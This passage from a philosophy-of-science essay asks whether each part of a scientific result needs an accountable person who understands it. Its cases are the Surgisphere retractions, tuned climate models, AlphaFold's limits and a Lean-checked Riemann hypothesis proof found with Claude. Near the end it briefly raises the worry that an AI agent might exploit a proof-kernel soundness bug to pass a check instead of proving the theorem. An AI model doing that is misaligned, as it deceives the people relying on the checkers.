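The other authors then arranged an independent review of the database. Surgisphere refused to transfer the full dataset, citing client agreements and confidentiality, and the reviewers withdrew. About two weeks after publication, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

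A second paper, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was retracted at almost the same time. It used Surgisphere records of 8,910 patients from 169 hospitals. Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Retraction*, explained that not all the authors had been able to see the raw data and that no outside auditor could see it. The Hospitalist reports that the academic co-authors of the two papers apparently had no access to the data. Mehra later said he had not done enough to ensure the source was suitable.

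The authors' "no longer" is odd, since they had not seen the dataset and were never in a good position to vouch for it. They had confidence in a colleague, as the ICMJE asks, but that confidence turned out to have little basis. The rule appeared to hold because Desai, the author best placed to understand the data, had signed the paper. But when others asked questions, Surgisphere would not supply the records that could have settled the matter.

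Outsiders caught the problem by comparing the paper's totals with public figures, without access to the database or special knowledge of how Surgisphere had compiled it. Their check resembled that of the student with the ruler in the lake survey, and it worked only because governments were publishing their own counts of cases and deaths. A false dataset about a disease that nobody else was counting might have gone undetected for much longer.

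*The Lancet* and its sister journals responded by changing the form that authors sign. More than one author must now have directly accessed and verified the data, and when academics work with a company, one of those authors must be an academic.

A defender of the rule has a good answer to these medical cases. In Levy's examples, nobody answers for the whole paper, which the rule allows. In the Surgisphere case, people failed to do what the rule requires. A competent statistician with access to the database could have examined the hospital records, so they were not a part of the result that no human could have understood. *Whose Responsibility?*, a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, similarly argues that many of the supposedly new ethical problems of large research networks are familiar problems of research integrity on a larger scale.

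The retractions support this answer. Both groups of authors withdrew their papers because they could not vouch for the data, without waiting to learn whether their conclusions about the drugs were false. They would have had no reason to do that if they had regarded the rule as a fiction.

### Climate models and offsetting errors

Climate models are a harder case for someone defending the rule. A general circulation model is a program that simulates the atmosphere and oceans, and it may contain several million lines of code, as Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) note in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*. It calculates large-scale winds and currents from the laws of physics. Clouds involve processes too small for it to calculate directly, so modellers represent their overall effect with simplified sub-models called parameterizations.

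A parameterization contains numbers that theory does not determine. One example, from Lenhard's *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016), is a number that controls how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers adjust, or "tune", this number until the whole model reproduces known observations, such as average cloud cover in the tropics. A cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen such numbers, most of them without a clear physical meaning. Because modellers judge each number by how the whole model behaves, tuning tends to make errors in different places cancel out.

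A toy model with two parts shows what this does. One part calculates how much greenhouse gases warm the planet, and the other calculates how much haze, meaning particles from smoke and industry that reflect sunlight, cools it. Suppose greenhouse gases have actually caused 1.5 °C of warming so far and haze 0.5 °C of cooling, but the model overestimates both by 0.5 °C. In the future, greenhouse warming doubles and cleaner air halves the haze.

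| | Greenhouse gases | Haze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, real world | +1.5 °C | −0.5 °C | +1.0 °C |
| Past, model | +2.0 °C | −1.0 °C | +1.0 °C |
| Future, real world | +3.0 °C | −0.25 °C | +2.75 °C |
| Future, model | +4.0 °C | −0.5 °C | +3.5 °C |

The model matches the past exactly and then overshoots by 0.75 °C. More generally, let the greenhouse part be too warm by *e* and the haze part too cold by the same amount. If the greenhouse effect grows by a factor *a* and the haze effect by a factor *b*, the total error is

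*ae* − *be* = (*a* − *b*)*e*.

Here that is (2 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.75. The errors cancel only as long as both effects change in the same proportion.

The specialists who wrote the two parts may each understand their own code perfectly, and each can explain it and point out that the model reproduced the past. But they can't tell from these explanations which part caused the overshoot. In this case it was the greenhouse part, which runs 1.0 °C too warm in the future, while the error in the haze part offsets 0.25 °C of that. They can run the program with greenhouse gases alone and get 2.0 °C, but they have no direct measurement of the Earth under those conditions to compare this with. If the haze specialist finds and corrects her mistake, the model gives 1.5 °C for the past instead of 1.0 °C, so improving one part makes the whole model look worse.

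Real models are more tangled than this, because their parts affect one another while the program runs. Haze changes clouds, for example, and clouds change how much sunlight reaches the ground. Lenhard and Winsberg, in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* (2010), call this "fuzzy modularity". The model is divided into parts, but people can't assess them one at a time. They conclude that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to have "analytic understanding" of a climate model, which means knowing how much each sub-model contributes to its successes and failures.

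Scientists can sometimes find the source of an error in a climate model. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) describes several cases. When a model at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research ran too warm with new emissions data, scientists ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and traced the problem mainly to the parts that produce clouds. In an older case, scientists used the output of 15 models to calculate how the oceans carry heat, and some results had heat flowing north across much of the Southern Hemisphere, which is the wrong direction. The scientists suspected the clouds, so they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed values, and the calculated direction was then correct.

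Lenhard and Winsberg could reply that blaming the clouds "mainly" does not establish how much each part contributed. O'Loughlin answers that one could say this about any diagnosis, so no evidence could count against their claim. He also offers a different explanation for the failures they cite, which come from projects that compared dozens of models. What each model's developers knew about its tuning largely stayed at their institution, and the models differed in too many ways for anyone to rerun them all hundreds of times while changing one thing at a time.

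O'Loughlin has the stronger argument in this exchange, but his examples don't fully answer the original worry. The scientists found the errors by experimenting on the whole model, and asking each specialist to explain her part would not have been enough. O'Loughlin says that no single scientist fully knows how a modern climate model was designed, tuned and tested. If the balance among the tuned numbers counts as a part of the model, as the links between people's work should, then perhaps only a team understands that part, while the rule requires that a person understand it.

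### Inherited code

The defender answered the medical cases by saying that somebody could have understood the part and should have. That can be untrue of old code. Suppose that a programmer chose the haze number in the toy model in 1998 and has since retired without leaving notes. Her successor, Amira, can read the line and see what it does. But she can't tell from the line that the number is twice what it should be, or that the programmer chose it because the greenhouse part ran too warm. When Amira corrects the number, the model stops matching the past, so she puts the old one back. Over the next ten years, her colleagues tune the clouds and the ocean around it, which makes it even harder to change.

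Lenhard and Winsberg call this generative entrenchment, a term they take from the philosopher William Wimsatt. They pay particular attention to kludges, clumsy fixes that work well enough in the current model, though people may not know why or how far they will keep working. Levy writes that some such models have developed in ways that are "now beyond retrieval", so that no one can responsibly answer for them or for the research that uses them.

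Amira has read the code, and reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the reason for the number, so she hasn't neglected a duty as Surgisphere's co-authors did. Making each person accountable only for her own contribution doesn't help either, because the number is now Amira's contribution. Even the original programmer may have known only that changing the number improved the model's total. In that case nobody ever understood why the number was right, and people kept it because the whole program gave good results. Amira is then in nearly the same position as someone using a part that an AI system made and no human can explain.

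The loss is not always permanent. O'Loughlin points out that modellers sometimes rewrite large amounts of code, and that climate scientists have published candid accounts of their tuning. Amira can also experiment. If she tries several haze numbers while changing the greenhouse part, she may find that the two compensate for each other, and so work out a reason nobody wrote down. This takes time and computing power, and with dozens of interacting numbers she may find several explanations that fit equally well.

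Inherited code therefore weakens the claim that people could rely on divided science because every part had a human who understood it and answered for it. That can't be the whole reason for a model like Amira's, because scientists also rely on the physics in the rest of the program and on how well its output matches observations. Someone who wants to rely on AI-made parts can cite this as a narrow precedent. It covers a number inside a program, where people largely understand the other parts and can change and rerun the program to see what effect the number has.

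## AlphaFold: relying on a part whose workings no one can follow

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, contains far more unexplained numbers than Amira's climate model. The training process set most of the numbers that determine its predictions, and no one can say why they give the right shape for a particular protein. Biologists rely on it anyway, and several philosophers have used it to argue about whether a measured record of success can replace a person who understands how a system works.

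### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and in water the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to know this shape because it affects what the protein does and which drugs bind to it. They can measure it, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but this is slow, expensive and not feasible for every protein. By 2020 the main public archive, the Protein Data Bank, held about 170,000 structures.

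AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Zakharova (2025) recounts its rise in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*. AlphaFold 2 appeared in 2021. AlphaFold 3 followed in 2024 and also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules that bind to proteins. By then the system had predicted over 200 million structures, more than a thousand times as many as people had measured by 2020. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

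DeepMind's engineers trained AlphaFold by giving it the sequences of proteins with known shapes and adjusting its parameters until its outputs matched those shapes. They know how they designed it, including the biology they built in, but they can't use the finished parameters to explain why one chain folds into a barrel and another into a bundle of coils. Scientists can't get that explanation from existing theory either, because they don't know a general principle for deriving a protein's shape from its sequence.

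### How people know that it is accurate

Nobody can follow how AlphaFold arrives at a prediction, so people test the predictions themselves. The best-known test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest that an essay from the scholarly society 4S describes as a biennial event for research groups from all over the world. The organizers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently measured but not yet made public, so competitors can't look up the answers or train on them. According to *Fold or flop*, a study of AlphaFold's predictions for whole organisms, AlphaFold 2 is about as accurate as experiment in favourable cases.

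AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 1. The score estimates how well the distances between atoms in that part of the prediction would match those in a measured structure. A score of 0.9 or more counts as very high, and one below 0.5 as very low. The score covers only local accuracy, so AlphaFold could predict both halves of a protein correctly, place them wrongly relative to each other, and still give high scores throughout.

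These scores partly answer an earlier objection to the reliability reply, that a success rate doesn't identify the bad outputs. A biologist can ignore the low-scoring stretches and use the rest. But the scores come from the same opaque system as the predictions, so people have to test the scores too.

AlphaFold's confidence score is sometimes too low. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* identified 551 predictions for human proteins that had a long, low-scoring stretch with a realistic shape, and some of these turned out to be mostly correct. Only 35 of the 551 had a measured structure that covered much of the low-scoring stretch. Proteins that are easy to measure tend to be the ones that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. Measured structures therefore come disproportionately from the easy cases, and AlphaFold's accuracy on them may overstate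 its accuracy overall.

### Where it fails

Recent studies have tested AlphaFold's limits on proteins that differ from the ones it learned from. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced between 5 and 70 per cent of the amino acids in 200 proteins. They chose replacements expected to do the most damage, such as a large amino acid that attracts water in place of a small one that repels it. With 40 per cent replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20 per cent replaced, its average overall confidence was 0.62, still above the 0.6 that people commonly treat as high.

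Feldman and his colleagues compared each prediction with AlphaFold's prediction for the undamaged protein. Nobody measured the damaged proteins' actual shapes, so some might have stayed folded, as AlphaFold predicted. That explanation is weaker for another 15 proteins in the study, which experiments had shown to change shape when particular regions mutate. The researchers mutated those regions, and AlphaFold's predictions again changed little.

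Other proteins switch between two shapes without any mutation. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports a test on 92 such proteins whose alternative shapes were in AlphaFold's training data. Researchers generated about 300,000 predictions and found the alternative shape for only 35 per cent of the proteins. When the alternative shape was not in the training data, they found it for one protein out of seven.

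Disordered regions, which are stretches of protein with no fixed shape, make up 30 to 40 per cent of the full set of human proteins, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. The paper also reports that AlphaFold 3 gave an ordered structure to 22 per cent of disordered amino acids in some cases.

Similar problems arise with the small molecules that bind to proteins, which matter most for drug design. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes a test in which researchers reversed electric charges on a protein, which should have stopped the molecule ATP from binding. The predicted position of the ATP stayed the same, and confidence in the prediction hardly fell. *SigmaDock* (2025), which presents a competing method, points out that AlphaFold 3's headline score of up to 84 per cent on one binding test was obtained without rigorously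 removing cases that resembled its training data.

AlphaFold is still successful with stable natural proteins. But these findings suggest that it often works by fitting a new sequence to shapes in its training data, a method that works well for proteins with familiar relatives but poorly for predicting the effects of damage.

### Koskinen's argument

Nobody understands why AlphaFold's prediction of a given structure is right. The developers are accountable for the system in general, and a biologist who publishes work based on the prediction is accountable for using it. Measuring the structure would expose an error, but people usually use AlphaFold to avoid having to measure it.

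Koskinen argues that when this understanding is missing, nobody can properly answer for the part either. She begins with the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. A colleague who invents data betrays the person who trusted her, whereas someone who relied on an alarm clock is only disappointed when it fails to ring. Scientists need to be able to trust one another in this stronger sense because, as Hardwig and Wagenknecht described, they often depend on work they couldn't check. They also depend on each other's value judgements, such as whether to count a borderline test result as a heart attack.

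Instruments fit into this arrangement without being trustworthy themselves, because a scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand trusts the people who do. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers and builders in the same way. As Koskinen reconstructs the accepted view, scientists may rely on an opaque instrument as long as someone trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it.

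Koskinen argues that some AI tools can't meet this condition, drawing on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's notion of essential opacity. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its results. It is *essentially* opaque to them if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know all of it. The Herschel telescope's star-tracker was opaque to astronomers only because of a trade secret. Koskinen thinks that many AI applications are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers. Scientists depend on these tools as they would on a specialist in another field, but there is no specialist to trust.

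She limits the argument to cases where the tool's output is supposed to justify a claim. She sees no difficulty if an opaque system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means.

Koskinen considers three ways to accommodate opaque tools. One comes from Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who argued in 2018 that scientists may rely on an opaque computation if testing, expert knowledge and a history of successful use show that it consistently gives reliable results. Koskinen accepts that many scientists reason this way, but she objects that it leaves out responsibility, because no one can answer for how the tool reached its results, however good they are.

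Another option is to treat people and instruments as a single system in which only the people are agents, as Ronald Giere did with the Hubble telescope. The whole system produces the knowledge, but someone is responsible for making sure each piece of equipment works. Koskinen replies that nobody can fully do this when an application is essentially opaque. The application becomes a "quasi-agent", which others depend on as they would on a colleague, though it can't take responsibility.

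The remaining option is to count the scientist and the tool as one extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the human can notice when something goes wrong. But a scientist who will notice when an image classifier labels a seagull a toaster may miss a subtler mistake that matters just as much. Andy Clark drops the requirement to monitor, because people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept memories unchecked, and that historians, for instance, question people's recollections. A scientific claim needs a justification that others can examine, however its author came to think of it, and an opaque tool may be unable to supply one.

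### Can people answer for what they don't understand?

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) denies that taking responsibility for a system requires fully understanding it. Full understanding could mean knowing everything relevant about how the system works inside, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable, which AI developers can do.

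Peters gives two examples against the more demanding meaning. Parents are responsible for damage their three-year-old causes, even though they often don't know why the child did it and the child's brain is more complex than any AI system. And researchers don't fully know how their own minds reach conclusions, so under the demanding meaning no researcher could take responsibility for her own work. Peters also worries that this meaning would help developers escape blame by saying that nobody understands their product.

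The example of the child is not enough to support Peters's argument, because a parent who pays for a broken window has not given anyone a reason to believe what the child says. If a three-year-old had measured the perch in the lake survey, the measurements would be useless even if his mother accepted the blame for every wrong number. When someone vouches for part of a result, other scientists need some assurance that the part is sound.

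The comparison with human minds is harder to dismiss. Koskinen answered it in a 2024 response, which Peters (2024) quotes at length in *Living with Uncertainty*. She wrote that trust requires someone who can, when asked, describe the basis of a study's classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. Human scientists can publicly provide everything that others need to evaluate a conclusion, even if their own thinking is partly hidden from them. Tools that try to explain an AI system's output after the fact can't provide this. She thinks developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for building tools for which they can't take *informed* responsibility.

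In his second reply, Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She supports the diagnosis by pointing to plaques in one region, describing her training and citing her past accuracy. Peters argues that explanation tools can provide the same sorts of support by highlighting the features that most influenced a system's output. Developers can test whether those features mattered by masking them and seeing whether the system does worse. Peters doesn't think reliability is enough on its own. He also wants experts to validate the system, scientists to help design it, developers to keep monitoring it, and the explanations to be sufficiently faithful to what happens inside it. Some uncertainty will remain, so he suggests trust should come in degrees.

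I doubt this would go far with a protein.

When the radiologist points to the plaques, a second radiologist can judge whether they support the diagnosis, because doctors already link plaques with the disease. A biologist who learns which amino acids most influenced an AlphaFold prediction can't judge it in the same way, because no known principle leads from those amino acids to the shape. Under Peters's account, AlphaFold's developers are answerable for how they trained and tested the system, but the account doesn't provide them with the reasons for any single structure.

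### Understanding the test instead of the tool

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Jakob Ortmann (2025) drops the demand for such reasons. He argues that relying on an opaque system requires reliability rather than trust, and offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. In his view, empirical tests must have compellingly shown that the system is reliable in the given context, and the researchers who ran them must be trustworthy and have done the job adequately.

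Koskinen's complaint that the reliability option leaves nobody to trust has less force against this version. Scientists still trust people, but those people understand the test instead of the tool. The organizers of CASP don't need to know how a competitor's program works. They can explain how they chose the proteins and scored the entries, and they would deserve blame if they let the answers leak. One could revise the rule to allow for this:

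> For every part of a scientific result, at least one accountable person understands either the part itself or the tests that show that its source is reliable for parts of that kind.

In the earlier notation, with T(*h*, *x*) meaning that person *h* understands tests that cover part *x*, the revised rule is

∀*x* ∃*h* ((U(*h*, *x*) ∨ T(*h*, *x*)) ∧ A(*h*, *x*)).

AlphaFold is a favourable example for Ortmann because a stable protein has a shape that experimenters can measure. Koskinen's point about value judgements applies better to a classifier that sorts borderline medical images, where two careful doctors might disagree about the right answer and anyone testing the classifier would have to choose which answer to count as correct.

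### Knowledge that no person has

Even if biologists are right to use AlphaFold's predictions, it is a further question whether the predictions are scientific knowledge. Most users take a structure from the database without measuring it. Zakharova sets out three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
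3. Scientific knowledge can't be inaccessible to every human.

Zakharova rejects the third. The case for the second is that astronomers know Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know a theory that predicts it. A good track record doesn't provide the same kind of knowledge. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets knows the odds, but she doesn't know from the odds alone that she will lose.

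To keep the first two claims, Zakharova has to suppose that AlphaFold contains a principle of protein folding, and that this principle belongs to scientific knowledge although no human knows it. On the philosopher Alexander Bird's account, something can be scientific knowledge even if no individual knows it, provided that it is the kind of thing one can state as a claim, that mechanisms exist to filter out falsehoods, and that it feeds into further research or decisions. This goes beyond Hardwig's community of knowers, in which each piece of the evidence was known to somebody.

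Zakharova assumes for the sake of argument that AlphaFold contains such a principle, and leaves open whether it matches how proteins fold. The mutation tests make that assumption harder to accept. A principle of folding should give different results when 40 per cent of a protein is replaced with amino acids chosen to disrupt it. If AlphaFold mainly fits sequences to familiar shapes, then by Zakharova's second claim its unconfirmed predictions are not scientific knowledge.

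It may be better to give up the second claim. The lottery comparison is imperfect because every ticket has the same odds, while AlphaFold's confidence varies from protein to protein. A high score for a natural protein with many measured relatives is evidence about that protein, and it seems reasonable to call the prediction knowledge if predictions with such scores have usually been right.

Later research provides some further checks. Song (2026) argues that AlphaFold's reliability comes from how its predictions are connected to other scientific products and communities, and not merely from matching external objects. In drug research, for example, chemists use a protein's predicted shape to design molecules and test the promising ones in the lab. But these tests check the shape only indirectly. A molecule may fail to bind for reasons other than a wrong shape, and it may bind even if the shape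 is wrong in another part of the protein.

### What a track record covers

Reliability is a good substitute for understanding when many similar cases have known answers. Suppose a tool was right in all of *n* independent test cases of the same kind as the one at hand. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So 300 successes without a failure are good evidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Experimenters keep publishing new structures of stable natural proteins, which biologists can use to check AlphaFold again.

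The same tool can be nearly useless for a neighbouring question. Imagine that Leila, a biologist, is studying an enzyme whose shape AlphaFold predicts correctly and with high confidence. She then learns that a patient has a mutated version, and she wants to know whether the mutation makes the enzyme unfold. AlphaFold gives almost the same shape as before. Say that it would do so 98 per cent of the time if the mutated enzyme held together and 95 per cent of the time if it fell apart. If Leila thought the chances were even beforehand, the chance that the enzyme holds together is now

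0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

She has learned almost nothing, despite the tool's excellent record on natural enzymes.

Understanding a tool can reveal such limits in advance. Ines, who calibrated the thermometers in the lake survey, knows without testing one that a mercury thermometer stops working at about −39 °C, because mercury freezes. Nobody could work out from AlphaFold's parameters how it would respond to heavily mutated proteins. Researchers had to test it on them, and they did so after many biologists had come to depend on the system. Relying on a track record in a new domain means assuming that the domain resembles the old one, which the record can't confirm.

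The problem is worse for a one-off argument, which may have no similar cases. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI systems, but this requires "a sound inductive basis", and it is not obvious what that would be here. Suppose an AI system produces a long, original argument that a volcanic eruption caused a particular medieval famine. The system has previously answered 980 out of 1,000 exam questions correctly, and 6 out of 20 research questions. Its record suggests a 98 per cent chance of being right if the argument is like an exam question and 30 per cent if it is like a research question, but it may be like neither. A historian could get a better estimate by reading the argument and judging its steps, but then she would be relying on understanding again. Mathematicians can use a formal proof to check a single argument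 directly instead of relying on understanding, but historians have nothing comparable.

Some parts also can't be checked against an independent measurement. If an AI system had supplied the haze part of the toy climate model, for instance, scientists could test only the model's total against observations. Žliobaitė (2025) describes AI methods of this sort as learned measurement instruments, which replace fixed measuring procedures that have a physical rationale. A scientist with the only thermometer on an expedition can still appeal to what physicists know about mercury. If she has a learned instrument that nobody can explain or compare with another, she can't appeal to a theory or a track record, and the instrument doesn't meet Ortmann's condition that someone has established its reliability.

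## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026: certified before it was understood

On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the AI system made by his employer, Anthropic. The proof was written in Lean code with no explanatory paper, and Alpöge said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Within a day, the Lean community had confirmed that it was correct. People were confident in the proof because computers had checked every step, which justified more confidence in a single new argument than a track record like AlphaFold's could have.

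### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, its value is

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other complex number except 1. A zero of the function is a number *s* for which ζ(*s*) = 0. The negative even numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are its "trivial" zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the others have real part ½, which puts them on a single vertical line in the complex plane.

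The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are about 2.2 billion billion primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by less than 20 billion. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Now that it is proved, the results that relied on no other unproved assumption are theorems too.

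### What Alpöge released

Alpöge, a junior fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows, already had a partial result. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) reports that in August he and Furman published a proof that more than 67.25 per cent of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line. An unreleased version of Claude had found that proof. The timeline in Alpöge's November announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November.

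The full proof has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and is nearly seven times as long as Mathlib, Lean users' shared library of mathematics. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it and almost no comments. The proof also establishes the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

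The announcement was a four-page note that described the mathematics only in fragments. According to Maier, the argument descends from Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials with zeros repeated many times, but whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea of instead using a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that carry functions attached to one group of symmetries over to another.

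Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had drafted a version in ordinary prose, but that it ran to over 250,000 pages and he did not want to publish anything so unreadable. Three days later he said this number was a joke. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages, which is still four times Axiom's estimate for the length of the proof classifying the finite simple groups.

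### How a kernel checks a proof

A computer can check an argument that nobody understands because the correctness of a formal proof depends only on its form. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition that goes back to David Hilbert about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "if *A*, then *B*", which together yield *B*. Here is a very short proof of this kind, with its first two lines as axioms:

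1. 6 is even.
2. If 6 is even, then 6 × 7 is even.
3. 6 × 7 is even.

To check line 3, a program looks for an earlier line that reads "if *A*, then 6 × 7 is even" and another that reads *A*. It finds both, so it accepts the line. It would still accept the line if "even" were a nonsense word, and it would reject "6 × 7 is prime" because no earlier lines imply it.

Lean's rules are more elaborate, but its kernel does the same job. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The person or machine that found the proof can be careless or dishonest, and the kernel will still reject a step that breaks the rules.

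A check weaker than the kernel's would have been of little use for a proof this long. Even if each of the 819,000 lemmas had a 99.999 per cent chance of being right, with independent errors, the chance that all were right would be only about 0.03 per cent. The kernel examines every lemma, so no such estimate is needed.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard published a guide on Xena to what "checked in Lean" means. He listed four questions that people should ask about a formal proof, especially if an AI system wrote it:

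1. Does the statement in Lean say what the theorem says in ordinary mathematics?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not a different one?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard illustrated the first question with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. He wrote two lines of Lean that seem to state the theorem for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*. The Lean statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile.

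Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon discover that mistake. A mistake that makes the statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such *n* exists. The kernel, which has no information about what Fermat wrote, would accept a one-line proof. So someone who knows the theorem has to read the statement.

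For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had done this before the proof existed. Alpöge's code proves a statement that was already in Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that specialists in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* ≠ −2(*n* + 1) for every natural number *n*, then Re(*s*) = ½.

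Here too a reader must know that Lean's natural numbers begin with 0. If they began with 1, the list of exceptions would start at −4 and the statement would be false, since −2 is also a zero.

The volunteers also ran a check that didn't depend on anyone's reading of the zeta function. They combined the proof with an existing formal result to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the hypothesis but is about the sum of a number's divisors, a much simpler idea. If Mathlib's version of the hypothesis had been too weak, it would have been very unlikely to imply this inequality.

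Few famous problems are as easy to state in Lean as the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library lacks the definitions.

The second question, whether the code compiles, takes computing power more than expertise to answer. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines and asked Buzzard to look at it, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann code is longer, but dozens of people reported compiling it. One was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of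 the release.

The third question is meant to catch a theorem that has the right name but doesn't state the Riemann hypothesis. Code elsewhere in a large project could redefine the symbol ζ without changing how the last line of the proof looks. The community therefore wrote a short file that states the hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

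To answer the fourth question, people first looked for hidden assumptions. An author can fill a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or with an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part. Rubinstein (2026) found in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The volunteers then exported the raw proof to a file of about 62 gigabytes, which contained no code that could interfere with a checker, and checked it with several kernels. The fastest finished in just over three minutes.

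On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof, though a few slow runs were still going. Lean's own kernel had rechecked every file on the first day but hadn't finished its single pass through the exported proof, and Maier reports that Buzzard was waiting for a full run of the official comparison tool. No checker rejected the proof, although some problems along the way looked like failures. One kernel hit its default time limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of another kernel stopped without a verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition, and the current version accepted the proof.

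### What people understood and what they answered for

| Part | Who understood it in November 2026 | Who answered for it | What would catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement | Specialists in Lean and number theory | The Lean and Mathlib communities | Reading the definition, or deriving known consequences |
| Lean's logic | Its designers, and logicians who have modelled it in set theory | Lean's developers | A formal proof that the logic is consistent |
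| The checkers | The programmers who wrote or supervised them | The same programmers | Disagreement between checkers |
| The argument | Nobody from end to end | Alpöge released it, but could not explain large parts of it | The checkers |

The rule in its original form fails for most of those 819,000 lemmas. Alpöge put his name to the announcement, and his reputation would have suffered if the proof had been wrong. But if a number theorist had asked him why a particular lemma held, he could often have answered only that the kernel accepted it.

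The proof satisfies the revised rule, which allows an accountable person to understand the tests instead of the part. It does so more securely than AlphaFold, because the kernels checked the exact lemmas the proof uses, whereas a biologist must assume that her protein resembles the ones in AlphaFold's tests.

### How independent the checkers were

All this depends on the kernels, which are programs and can have bugs. In August 2026 people found soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel, which could let it accept a false proof, and its developers fixed them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of such discoveries that year, in other checkers as well, because AI models had become very good at finding these bugs. People also worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug when the real proof was too much work. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked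 it to.

The usual protection is to check a proof with several kernels. Suppose each of four kernels has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof. If they err independently, the chance that all four accept it is (1/1,000)⁴, or one in a trillion. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that they share a fault that makes them all accept it, the total is about one in 10,000. Adding a fifth kernel that would share the fault hardly changes this risk, which depends mostly on what the kernels have in common.

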